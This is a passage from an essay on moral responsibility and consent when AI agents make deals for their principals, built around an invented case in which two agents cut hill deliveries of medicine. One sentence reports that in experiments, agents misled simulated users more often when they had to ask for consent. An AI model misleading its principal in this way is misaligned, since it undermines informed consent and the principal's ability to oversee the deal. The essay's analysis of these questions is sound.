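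There may also be nobody to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's argument that there is a growing *responsibility gap*: as machines become more complex and harder to control, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the machines do. One reply is that somebody chose to use a machine they couldn't predict. That is a good reason to blame a reckless company, but a weaker reason to blame one that tested its agent carefully and was unlucky. Even if nobody is to blame, someone can still owe compensation, as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that came without warning.

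When agents recruit other agents, it is harder to determine who answers for a decision. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether a recruited agent, or *subagent*, should have to disclose information only to the agent that appointed it, or also to the human principal. If only the appointing agent learns what happened, the principal may be answering for a deal she can't reconstruct.

### What a principal agrees to in advance

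Someone who sets an ethical profile may not have agreed to every deal her agent makes under it. Alice grades four kinds of claim in the airport, so another passenger could have any of 15 combinations of them. She is injured and grades injury at 3, so her robot would give way to 12 of the 15. Alice could read that list in a minute, and she might be surprised that it includes an elderly passenger with a dog. The 17 dispositions used in the tests would give 131,071 combinations, too many for anyone to check.

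A grade of 2 for elderly people doesn't tell Alice how often she will have to wait or what she might miss. A defender of profiles could point out that people often consent to outcomes they can't predict, as when someone accepts a fair bet and so agrees to lose if the dice go against him. But he knows how much he can lose, like a buyer who gives her agent a limit of $100.

Consent through a profile is therefore more convincing when the principal knows roughly the worst that can happen, has seen some typical results and can withdraw. The agent could ask for her approval whenever a deal falls outside the range of results she has seen. That would help only if the agent described the deal accurately, but in the experiments with simulated users, agents misled users more often when the agents had to ask for consent.

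*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for the other side to confirm automatically what a principal has authorised an agent to do. This would prevent many disputes about whether a contract is binding, but it can't show that the principal understood what she was authorising. Even if she did, she could consent only for herself, so Alice can give up her own place in the lift but can't use her profile to give up anyone else's.

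### Twenty parcels in the hills

In an invented case, a pharmacy sends 1,000 parcels of medicine a week, 980 to a town and 20 to farms in the hills. Town parcels take 12 hours and hill parcels take 24. The pharmacy's manager tells his agent to cut costs and keep the average delivery time below 24 hours. The courier company's owner tells her agent to raise profits, and chooses a ready-made ethical profile that gives a high weight to reducing pollution.

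The agents agree that the van will go to the hills once a week instead of every day. This saves $200 a week, which they split equally. Hill patients now wait about 84 hours on average, so the average over all parcels is

(980 × 12 + 20 × 84) / 1,000 ≈ 13.4 hours.

This is well within the manager's limit, which would have allowed each hill patient to wait 25 days. Both agents told the truth, the contract is legal, and the van pollutes less. Then a farmer runs out of heart medicine and ends up in hospital.

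Both agents followed their instructions, but the agreement is wrong. It saves each firm $100 a week by putting a few patients in danger, and the patients had no say. The manager would be horrified, but he authorised it, because he asked for a low average wait and set no limit on how long any one patient could wait. He may have to give the courier notice before he can end the contract.

He also has the most to answer for. The pharmacy knew what was in the parcels and had a duty of care towards its patients, which it couldn't pass on to a program. A second instruction, that no parcel take longer than 48 hours, would have prevented the harm. The courier's owner is partly to blame if she saw the new schedule and knew that the parcels contained medicine. Her profile doesn't excuse her, because caring about pollution doesn't cancel her duty to the people on her route.

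Different facts would shift the blame, although it seems fair that the farmer should always be able to turn to the pharmacy first.

| What an inquiry finds | Who is mainly to blame | Who should compensate the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| The manager set only an average | The manager | The pharmacy |
| He set a 48-hour limit, but the agent ignored it because of a fault its developer knew about | The developer | The pharmacy, which can then claim from the developer |
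| The marketplace had switched off a warning about customers who lose service, and told nobody | The marketplace | The pharmacy, which can then claim from the marketplace |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem | Nobody | The pharmacy, because it chose to delegate and benefited from doing so |

Now suppose the courier already had a contract to collect milk from the farms every morning. A daily delivery would have cost nothing extra, so the agents would have kept it, and the farmer would have had his medicine on time. That agreement would have been right, but the agents would deserve no more credit for it than a shopkeeper who gives correct change to bring in customers.
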